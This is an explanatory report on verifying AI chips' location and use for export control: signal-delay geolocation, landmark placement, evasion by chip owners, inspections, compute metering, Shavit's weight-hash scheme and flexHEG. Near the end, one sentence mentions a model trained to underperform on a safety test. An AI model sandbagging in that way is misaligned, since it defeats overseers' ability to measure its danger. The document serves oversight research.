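A GPS receiver, which calculates its position from satellite signals, would be far more precise than signal delay, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons not to rely on it. Satellite signals do not dependably reach a chip through the walls, metal racks and radio noise of a data centre. The signals available to civilians are also unencrypted, so a receiver cannot distinguish them from imitations sent by a nearby transmitter. Researchers at the University of Texas once used such imitations to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong, and another team built a working attack for about $200.

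Some newer satellite signals, such as the authenticated navigation messages from Europe's Galileo system, are harder to forge. An undated, unsigned outline of how to build a verification system, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals as a supplement for data centres near sensitive borders. However, the owner would have to install the antenna and could therefore control what reaches the receiver. IAPS warns that even encrypted signals may be open to replay.

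IP addresses are easier to collect but no more reliable. Location checks based on them are easily spoofed with VPNs or proxies, which relay traffic through another machine, according to Smith, Lopez and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft internet standard by engineers at Intel, Telefónica and other companies. Methods based on nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi networks are little better. IAPS cites a demonstration that defeated one such method for less than $120.

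IAPS considers these methods adequate for a company that has little to gain from lying and a lot to lose if regulators find out, but a smuggler does not have the same incentives.

### Timing a signed reply

The exchange uses the same challenge and signed reply as ordinary attestation, but the landmark also times it. The landmark starts its clock when it sends the random number and stops it when the reply arrives, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock of its own.

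The greatest possible distance is then

d ≤ v × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The division by two is needed because the signal goes out and comes back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for up to 100 km of distance if the signal travelled by fibre, and 150 km if it somehow travelled at the vacuum speed.

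Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Seoul, and the regulator wants to rule out the Chinese port of Qingdao, about 600 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal takes 4 ms to travel from Seoul to Qingdao and back. If a landmark in Seoul receives the chip's reply in less than 4 ms, the chip cannot be in Qingdao, whatever equipment its owner has. If the regulator assumes that the signal travelled through fibre, a reply in less than 6 ms is enough. Ruling out all of China requires tighter limits, about 2.7 ms at vacuum speed and 4 ms through fibre, because Chinese territory comes within about 400 km of Seoul.

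The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each millisecond of computation adds 100 km to the fibre-speed bound. This error can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so it can't help a distant chip pass the check, but it can make a chip at its declared location fail a tight limit. Network congestion has the same effect, so the anonymous *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends setting up the encrypted connection first, then taking about 20 timed readings in a row and keeping the shortest.

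Most AI accelerators cannot run this exchange themselves, so the server's CPU handles the network traffic for them. The CPU must only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed, and it must never hold a copy of the accelerator's credentials. Otherwise the landmark would be timing a CPU that might have stayed in Malaysia while the accelerator went to China. Because the accelerator itself must sign, the measured delay always includes its signing time.

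### Combining several landmarks

One reading puts the chip somewhere inside a circle centred on the landmark. A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If two landmarks 600 km apart each receive a reply in 3.5 ms, each circle has a radius of 350 km at fibre speed. The overlap is a lens about 100 km wide and 360 km long, with roughly a sixteenth of the area of either circle. A third landmark off to one side would usually shorten the lens. If the circles do not overlap at all, at least one reading or one landmark's recorded position is wrong.

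On the internet, the circles are often much larger than they need to be because data rarely take the shortest route. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to a web server in New York, 7,500 km away. The packet travelled about 11,050 km, passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The effect can be far worse within East Asia. IAPS gives an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. In theory, a reply that takes 356 ms could have come from 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that delay can't rule out any location on Earth.

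Engineers can shrink the circles by calibration. The landmarks' positions are known, so engineers can time messages between them to find what delay is normal for a given distance in that region. The unsigned outline takes its calibration method from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues. For each delay, the method sets a maximum distance that about 95% of the observed pairs fall within.

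Calibration improves the estimate but no longer guarantees a maximum distance. One pair in twenty was farther apart than the curve allowed, and a chip with an unusually direct connection would look closer than it is. The formula with a fixed signal speed has no such exceptions, as long as the speed is right. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that network measurements are not sufficient on their own but can add confidence to other evidence. That conclusion is fair for calibrated estimates, but it understates the value of a very fast reply from a chip whose key is still secret, which is about the strongest evidence of location available.

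### Finding a chip and clearing a chip

IAPS separates two tasks with very different requirements. The harder one, which it calls the general geolocation problem, is to find a chip anywhere in the world without knowing beforehand where it might be. This would let a regulator search for undeclared clusters of chips. But picking out a cluster requires a resolution of a few kilometres, and that requires landmarks in every direction. The chip's owner can also frustrate the search by delaying the replies, since every added millisecond enlarges the circles within which the chip could be.

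The easier task is to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. The regulator starts from a declared location and checks whether the chip's reply reaches a nearby landmark quickly enough. One landmark may be sufficient. A smuggler gains nothing by delaying the reply, because a slow reply fails the test. A fast reply clears the chip, but a slow one is inconclusive, because the chip may be in China or its traffic may have taken a longer route, for example through Stockholm.

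IAPS illustrates the easier task with real ping times between cities. In both of its cases, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the closest landmark is in Osaka because the exercise assumes there is none in Tokyo.

In the first case, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. The average one-way signal time to Osaka is 4.665 ms, which multiplied by the signal speed of 200 km per ms gives 933 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers most of Japan and much of Korea but does not reach China, so IAPS concludes that it is implausible that the chip was smuggled. The circle also includes part of North Korea, but IAPS dismisses that possibility because a signal from there would be extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms over the country's poor connections.

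In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted firm in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km, which covers most of China. Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka, so the signal took around three and a half times as long as it would have through a straight fibre. The reading leaves the owner's claim unproven but does not show that the chip is in Shanghai, or even in China. IAPS recommends an investigation.

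### Honest chips that fail

The first case passes only narrowly, because China's closest point to Osaka, near where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 950 km away, just outside the 933 km circle. The calculation also assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. At vacuum speed, the same delay gives a radius of 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the check.

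After a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, IAPS expects the vacuum-speed limit to fail to clear honest chips often, perhaps in more than half of cases. This is a rough impression rather than a measured rate, and it must depend heavily on how far the chips were from the landmarks. But it suggests that a sparse network would leave many honest chips uncleared if it used this limit, which nobody can beat.

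The number of failures investigators must look into depends heavily on how often chips that have not been diverted fail the test. Suppose 10,000 chips are tested and smugglers have diverted 500 of them. If all 500 fail, and so do half of the other 9,500, there are 5,250 failures, and fewer than one in ten is a diverted chip. If only 1% of the other 9,500 fail, there are 595 failures, and more than four in five are diverted chips. An agency with few inspectors would be overwhelmed by 5,250 failures. In practice the load would be somewhat lighter, because all the chips in a data centre share its connection and tend to pass or fail together, so a single visit might explain thousands of failures.

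The unsigned outline also proposes flagging a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. This deals with temporary congestion but doesn't help a data centre whose traffic always takes a detour, which needs a closer landmark.

### Tests on real hardware

Engineers have demonstrated the basic exchange on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used servers on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. A verifier might therefore be able to rent landmark servers instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives an accuracy figure or describes an attempt to deceive the system, so the demonstration mainly shows that an existing chip can take part in the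 exchange.

Estimates differ on how long a full version would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald list it among the methods the government could put in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but estimates it would take two to four years, and describes its precision as relatively low. Nvidia has built its own way to estimate a chip's location from latency, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

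The best-documented measurements come from Alpay and Alpay's *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). They rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could check the claimed location without Nvidia's help. For a server said to be in Sofia, they obtained usable timings from 30 of 48 landmarks. The smallest circle in which these timings placed the server still had a radius of 3,168 km. They also checked 11 false locations against the timings, and report that the test rejected 9 of them, including Tokyo, Mumbai and New York, and accepted the true site.

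The paper's table lists only ten false locations. The test rejected nine and accepted Reykjavik, so the correct score may be nine out of ten. Rejecting Sydney as the location of a server in Bulgaria is also fairly easy. With a circle of more than 3,000 km, the test could place the server on a continent but not distinguish between neighbouring countries.

The results were much better when Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction and used more landmarks. For a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they took timings from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network for measuring the internet. They discarded one device because its reply arrived faster than is physically possible from its registered position, which was presumably wrong. Timings from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The closest device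 received its reply in 0.79 ms, which by the formula puts the server within 79 km of it. For a server with an older V100 chip, the closest reliable landmark was farther away, and the error grew to 270 km.

These tests show how well signal delay can locate a server over ordinary internet connections when nobody is cheating. They located the servers rather than the GPUs, because the devices timed a reply from an open network port and the GPU took no part. Alpay and Alpay link the GPU to the server with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of tiny timing differences in the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also proposes such a fingerprint as a replacement for stored keys. But Alpay and Alpay measured the fingerprint separately from the network delay, so a dishonest provider could in principle keep a server at the claimed site and the GPU somewhere else. An enforcement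 system would still need the timed reply to come from the chip.

Other accuracy claims are in the same range. The unsigned outline reports median errors below 100 km in research that used 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar precision in the United States with 450. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a proposed US law on location verification, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). IAPS cites one study with a median error under 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage, but puts the range for such methods generally at 10 to 1,000 km. Half of all readings have errors larger than the median. For enforcement, it would be more useful to know how often a system wrongly fails a chip that is where it should be or passes one that has been diverted. Measuring this would require trials in the countries concerned.

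### Where to put the landmarks

The number of landmarks depends on how close the permitted sites are to a restricted country. The table gives a round-trip time for each place, and a faster reply rules that place out. The first two distances are from IAPS, and the others are approximate.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
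| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| Osaka | Nearest part of China | 950 km | 6.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan, China | 1,900 km | 12.7 ms | 19 ms |

Malaysia, which features in several smuggling cases, is one of the easier countries to cover. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur with a landmark in the same city should be able to reply well within 12 ms, so the regulator could apply the vacuum-speed limit without failing many chips that are where they are declared to be. IAPS's Tokyo case would also become easy with a landmark in Tokyo, because a reply in 2 ms would put the chip within 300 km even at vacuum speed. Gdansk is far harder, because the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for the chip to sign it.

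IAPS therefore suggests only a few landmarks each for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, and about one per major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia. It expects several dozen at most to be enough for the whole world. According to the unsigned outline, landmarks should connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, and should not sit behind a cloud company's private network, which can add delay.

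IAPS estimated that this system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

Later estimates are much higher. Transformer cites an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. This matches Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network, to which they add up to $1 million for developing the firmware. The increase comes from both a larger network and a higher price per server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that good accuracy worldwide could require up to 500 landmarks, but that a network concentrated on high-risk areas could be smaller. Even the top of the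 range is about the price of a few hundred high-end chips. None of these figures includes the investigators who would follow up failed location checks, and they may well be the larger expense.

### Attempts to manipulate the timing

Researchers developed most delay-based methods to catch cloud companies that move customers' data abroad to save money. IAPS points out that such companies have much weaker motives and fewer resources than a smuggling network or a state. An owner determined to mislead the verifier can try to slow down or speed up replies, or interfere with the landmarks.

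The regulator sets a time limit in advance for replies from a chip at the declared site. A chip that takes longer remains unverified, so adding delay works against the owner. Delay is more of a problem when the regulator is trying to locate a chip from scratch, because it enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers notes that an area covering much of the globe would itself look suspicious, but IAPS cautions that ordinary network conditions can also produce a vague result and that the two causes are hard to tell apart.

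Faster replies are the more serious concern. An owner whose connection is better than the public internet can avoid the usual detours and congestion. According to IAPS, much of the research assumes that nobody will do this. The effect depends on how the verifier converts time into distance. With a calibrated curve, the chip would appear closer than it is. With a fixed limit based on the speed of light in fibre, a private fibre line could approach the limit but not beat it. Only a signal sent mostly through air or space could beat it. IAPS thinks a sophisticated attacker could conceivably do this but doubts it would be practical, because converting the signal at both ends takes time. No signal could beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

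Nearby landmarks make the stricter limit practical. If an honest chip can answer in 1 ms, the regulator can set the limit far below the time needed to reach the nearest restricted country and still clear almost all honest chips. Nearby landmarks also leave less room for an owner to shift the apparent location. But they cost more, and each one is a computer that someone could break into. IAPS advises hardening them and is wary of placing any in a country that might tamper with them. *BFT-PoLoc* describes a way to calculate a chip's location accurately even if some landmarks report false times. This method needs several landmarks per chip, so it would not help a regulator who clears chips using a single server.

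A chip registry, which records each chip's identifier, owner and declared location, rules out many of the remaining ways to evade the check, because a smuggler has to make a chip appear to be at a particular address rather than just somewhere outside China. IAPS reasons that smugglers would then need chips registered close to where they intended to use them, which is difficult to arrange in quantity. A registry would also record each chip's past response times. If a chip's response time has been about 2 ms for a year and suddenly rises to 30 ms, either the data centre has changed its connection or somebody has moved the chip.

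IAPS expects these measures to deter companies that fear exposure, and probably also covert smugglers, who would have to keep their deception consistent across every reading. It does not claim that they would stop a state that does not mind being caught, though such a state would face extra costs and make occasional mistakes. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, which they define as difficult to evade for all the adversaries they consider, including state-linked ones. However, they say the rating reflects their judgement rather than testing, and their paper lists ways to evade the method. IAPS's 2024 assessment is easier to defend, at least until someone publishes an adversarial trial.

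### Silent, stored and air-gapped chips

A chip can answer a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method therefore cannot locate chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. After smuggled chips arrive, a buyer in Shenzhen who knows about the system has every reason to block them from contacting a landmark. Most diverted chips would probably stop responding and never produce a suspicious reading.

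A chip may also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. It may be a spare on a shelf or may have broken down, or the data centre may have lost its connection. Firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so even an honest owner has to change the network settings before the chip can take part in the check. Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning their operators keep them off outside networks for security.

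Reporting rules can make a missing reply more informative. The unsigned outline would require owners to report events such as the resale or retirement of a chip. A regulator could also set a deadline for the first reply. If export terms required every chip to answer a landmark within 60 days of delivery, a chip diverted in transit would be exposed on day 61 by its missing reply. The regulator would need a registry of exported chips to notice this. A missing reply could still have an innocent explanation, so the next step has to be a physical check.

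Inspectors can visit the site and compare serial numbers with the registry. This is the most direct method, but it is slow and expensive, and owners can stage what the inspectors see. In the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, US prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment runs and, for stronger confirmation, have a powered-on chip attest to its identity. A replica has no key with which to sign the attestation. This check would also work in an air-gapped data centre, where the inspector's own laptop could send the challenge from a few metres away.

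A cheaper option is remote video, in which staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them where to go and which server to open. Since software can now generate convincing video in real time, the auditor should ask for unplanned actions, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied. Another option is to use fixed cameras that keep one another in view. CAIS Action Fund notes that, for air-gapped sites, the proposed US law would accept on-site audits, inventories and certifications instead of network checks.

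Avellar and Grunewald also describe a method in which the regulator picks serial numbers at random from the registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country in time. In the Malaysian case, where a smuggler moved all 2,400 chips after the inspection, a request for any one of them would probably have exposed the scheme. If an owner had diverted only a tenth of a large stock, a request for 20 random chips would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip.

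The burden on honest owners would be modest. Data centres already remove chips that fail, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. The government could lend a replacement while it examined the original. The burden on embassies would be greater, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few countries where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

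## How a chip could report what it is used for

To catch an operator secretly training a model above a legal threshold, a verifier has to know how much computing the chip has done and, ideally, what kind. Attestation and location checks would not reveal such a run. No measurement on the chip can identify the customer, so the November 2026 rule on remote access still depends on cloud providers knowing who rents from them.

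Ansari notes that providers already log the hardware each customer uses, the chip-hours, the network layout and the power draw, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. A regulator that trusts the provider may need little else. Reports from the chip itself become valuable when the company under scrutiny owns its chips, or when one government must rely on figures from another government's data centres.

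### What a GPU already measures

Nvidia GPUs have taken basic readings of their own activity for several generations. Software on the server can read how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds and the data flow in each direction between the GPU and the CPU. Reading these once a second does not noticeably slow the chip. The H100 also has more detailed performance counters. According to Ansari, these track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on the links between GPUs.

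Nvidia designed the performance counters for debugging, and nothing protects them from the chip's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress on-device counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Nvidia's full confidential mode gives the strongest evidence about a chip's firmware, but it turns these counters off and so gives the least evidence about the chip's workload.

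Detailed readings can also be very slow to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a system that reads 24 performance counters through one of Nvidia's debugging tools and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown is impractical in a data centre, so continuous monitoring has to use readings that are quick to collect or a meter built for the purpose.

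### Bounding a training run

O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to meter a chip's use, which they call compute accounting. Secure hardware on the chip would record clock cycles or another measure of activity, then sign the reading with the chip's private key. A regulator could check the signatures and add up the readings from all the chips in a training run. A licence scheme could use the same meter to stop a chip that had used up its allowance, but reporting requires only the signed readings.

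The calculation is

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of its peak arithmetic that the chip actually achieves. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days and wants to show that it stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the H100's peak at 16-bit precision is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the meters record only time, the regulator has to assume full utilisation, and the upper limit comes to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The company may have complied, but it cannot prove it.

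If the meters also record that utilisation averaged 40%, the total falls to 6.2 × 10²⁵, below the threshold of 10²⁶. The run would reach that threshold only at 64% utilisation, so the total would stay below it even if the meters were off by several percentage points. The same run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about two weeks.

The precision of the arithmetic affects the count more than a small error in the meter does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integers as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice the 16-bit figure. If the company's chips had spent the 90 days on 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of that peak, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. A useful meter has to record which kind of operation it is counting. Nvidia's ordinary utilisation reading would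 not be enough, because it gives the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU, regardless of how much arithmetic the program did.

### Training or serving

Even with a signed total for each chip, the regulator would not know what the operations were for. Thresholds apply to the computing used to train a single model, but companies also use their chips to serve models (answer customers' queries), which involves mostly the same kind of arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its data centre's computing on serving and 20% on training, when the whole site is working on one large training run. The regulator could not detect this from the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

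Serving a model needs only a forward pass, in which the chip computes the model's output. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the chip works backwards from the output to find how to adjust each of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. As a result, power draw and memory use vary over time differently in training than in serving.

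Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could recognise training from the basic readings alone. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, serving, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Then, for five rounds, they disguised training as something else and retrained the classifier to catch the disguise. Overall, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. On types of disguise it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged 92 to 95%, depending on whether the average included disguises designed by studying the classifier. On the hardest workloads, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87%.

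This is better evidence than existed a few months earlier, when Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, so they don't show how the method would perform on a cluster of 20,000. The classifier also flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At a site with 10,000 non-training jobs, that would mean about 300 false alarms. A regulator could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but would then miss more training runs. Above all, the results assume that the owner cannot tamper with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that if the owner controls the machine, only additional protection in the hardware could guarantee that.

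Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that would work without such protection. In their method, the verifier sends the GPU a series of computing puzzles and times the answers. A GPU busy with other work has less spare capacity, so it tends to answer late. One type of puzzle uses the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, and another tests whether data are in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower. The method needs no trusted firmware, but it uses some of the capacity it measures, and a late answer shows only that the GPU was busy. The researchers present the timings as rough indicators of use, not as proof.

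### Adding up many chips without double counting

A regulator also has to know which chips worked on the same model. A developer could spread a run over several data centres or cloud companies, each of which would report a total below the threshold. It could also train in stages and declare each stage as an unrelated run. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are much smaller than frontier systems, but the technique is improving.

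One way to establish which chips worked together is to encrypt the traffic between them. Under a protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, the operator declares in advance which chips will exchange data. Each chip encrypts what it sends and gives the decryption key only to its declared partners, so no other chip can read the data. AI companies also have a reason to want this encryption, because it protects their models from theft.

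Even with a complete list of chips, adding up their operations can give the wrong total. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. The new result took 3,000 operations in total. But if B labels it "3,000" and A adds this to its own 2,000, A's counter reaches 5,000 because it counts A's work twice. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the error would soon exceed the true total.

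Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each chip keep a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data. Their method relies on an interlock, a component that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through.

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new identifier for the session and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log of identifiers and counts.
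3. The receiving interlock copies any entries it does not have. For a chip already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. The sum of the entries is the most computing that could have contributed to the data.

In the example, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips in a large run exchange. The total can be too high, because passing data between two unrelated jobs merges their counts.

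The count of operations can also be too low if a run builds on earlier work. A developer could stop a run just below the threshold, save the half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and certify its hash, or that the interlock could accept large amounts of it only after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer aiming for 10²⁷ would need ten runs. The nine delays between them would total 27 months, or 30 by Petrie and Aarne's count of ten restarts. Such a delay would slow a patient developer but not stop one, and it would inconvenience honest developers, who regularly build on earlier models.

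### Shavit's scheme for checking a declared run

Another approach is to make developers account for the models on their chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save traces of the models in their memory, so that inspectors could later compare these traces with the training runs the developer had declared.

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across chips, each holding millions or billions of numbers. These numbers change with every training step, and the chance of another run producing the same ones is negligible. The scheme can therefore use a copy of one chip's portion as a fingerprint of the run at that moment.

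1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly halts the work and copies the weights to the owner's storage. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in a harmless model just before each copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data in the order the model received them, the training settings and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
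3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors check it by repeating a few short segments of the training.

The developer can keep its data and model private. It first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which would expose any later change to it. It then loads the transcript itself into a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors learn whether the transcript passed the check and whether the run followed the rules.

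Sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If a developer with 100,000 H100s spent a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, the run would occupy about 4,000 chips at peak speed, or 4% of the total. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will store at least one in any 30-day period. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and 59 picks give a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, since 1 − (1 − 0.038)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.9. Shavit arrives at 60 inspections a year. Real chips run below their peak, so a real run would need more chips and be easier to find.

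Smaller runs take many more inspections to catch. For the same developer, Shavit's figures are 771 inspections a year for a run of about 10²⁵ operations and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The guarantee also covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because evidence from before that point may come from a run that was still legal.

Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021. His assumed stock, equivalent to 30 million H100s, was far above the actual stock at the time, but Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents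 by the end of 2025.

The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript check, because a dishonest developer could try to construct a false transcript that ends in the right weights. Computer scientists had already studied a related problem, proof of learning, in which someone has to prove that they trained a model. Researchers later found ways to defeat the first solution. Shavit considers his version harder, because the developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Small hardware variations also make honest repetitions of the same training diverge, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, which makes forgery somewhat easier.

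Requiring the developer to commit to its data and settings before the run starts would help, because the developer could not yet know which weights the chips would record. This approach doesn't work well for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data during the run.

The firmware also cannot reliably tell training from other work, such as climate modelling, or locate the weights in memory. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. Inspectors could then vouch for the monitored chips but would not know what the exempt ones were doing.

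### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Shavit's scheme needs inspectors and a trusted cluster for every check. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the checking into the chip's housing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which began as an idea of the computer scientist David Dalrymple, a co-author. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor with a published design. Breaching the enclosure would wipe the keys inside. The design depends on this because an owner who could open the enclosure unnoticed could feed the processor false readings.

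In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock on the chip's only connection to the outside. All instructions and data entering the enclosure, including training data and results from other chips, pass through the interlock. The processor may also read the chip's memory, performance counters and power draw. To hide what the chip is used for, an owner would then have to falsify several kinds of evidence and keep them consistent.

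The simplest check is the operation count described above. For more demanding claims, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each step as it happens, for example that the chip has multiplied two particular tables and stored the result at a given address. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of these results and compares them with what is in memory, so it does not need to be as fast as the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about the power of one of the 192 identical processing blocks in a Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck around 0.5% of the work. That is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a developer falsified 1,000 results and each had an independent 1-in-192 chance of being rechecked, the probability that all 1,000 escaped would be about 0.5%.

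The results of these checks then have to be combined across the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, so 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte a second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. An operation count is easy to condense into a short log, but to check a claim such as "this run used no reinforcement learning", the processors would have to analyse the record jointly. Petrie and Aarne list that kind of check as a research project.

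Only the chip's ordinary output and a signed certificate leave the enclosure. The guarantee processor can encrypt the output so that only approved recipients can read it. A developer could use a certificate to show that it had trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would check the signature without seeing the weights, the data or the exact number of operations. Because the claim is checked inside the enclosure, the developer does not have to show its trade secrets to an inspector.

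A certificate covers only what its rule checks, so it could confirm the amount of computing precisely without showing whether the model is dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could also certify a model's score on a safety test, but they acknowledge that it is very hard to prove that nobody has trained the model to underperform on that test. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules.

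### Retrofitted and integrated versions

A developer could do part of this without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the checks, summarised below. The times are their estimates. The estimate for integrated hardware covers the period from when the chip maker starts work until the new chips have replaced the old ones in frontier development.

| Version | Who has to cooperate | Time | Main weakness |
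|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU | Data-centre operator | Shortest | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware update | Maker of the component, who signs its firmware | 2–4 years | Relies on the protection already in the hardware |
| Retrofitted hardware | Data-centre operator, preferably with the chip maker | 2–4 years | Easier for an attacker to separate from the chip |
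| Hardware integrated into the chip or its board | Chip maker | 3.7–7.9 years | Leaves out every chip already sold |

For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster. Other firms already make such cards, and Amazon installs its own. They think an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to between 40 and 90 person-years of work, excluding integration. The large cloud companies would still have to give up network equipment and software they have built for themselves, which may be harder than the engineering.

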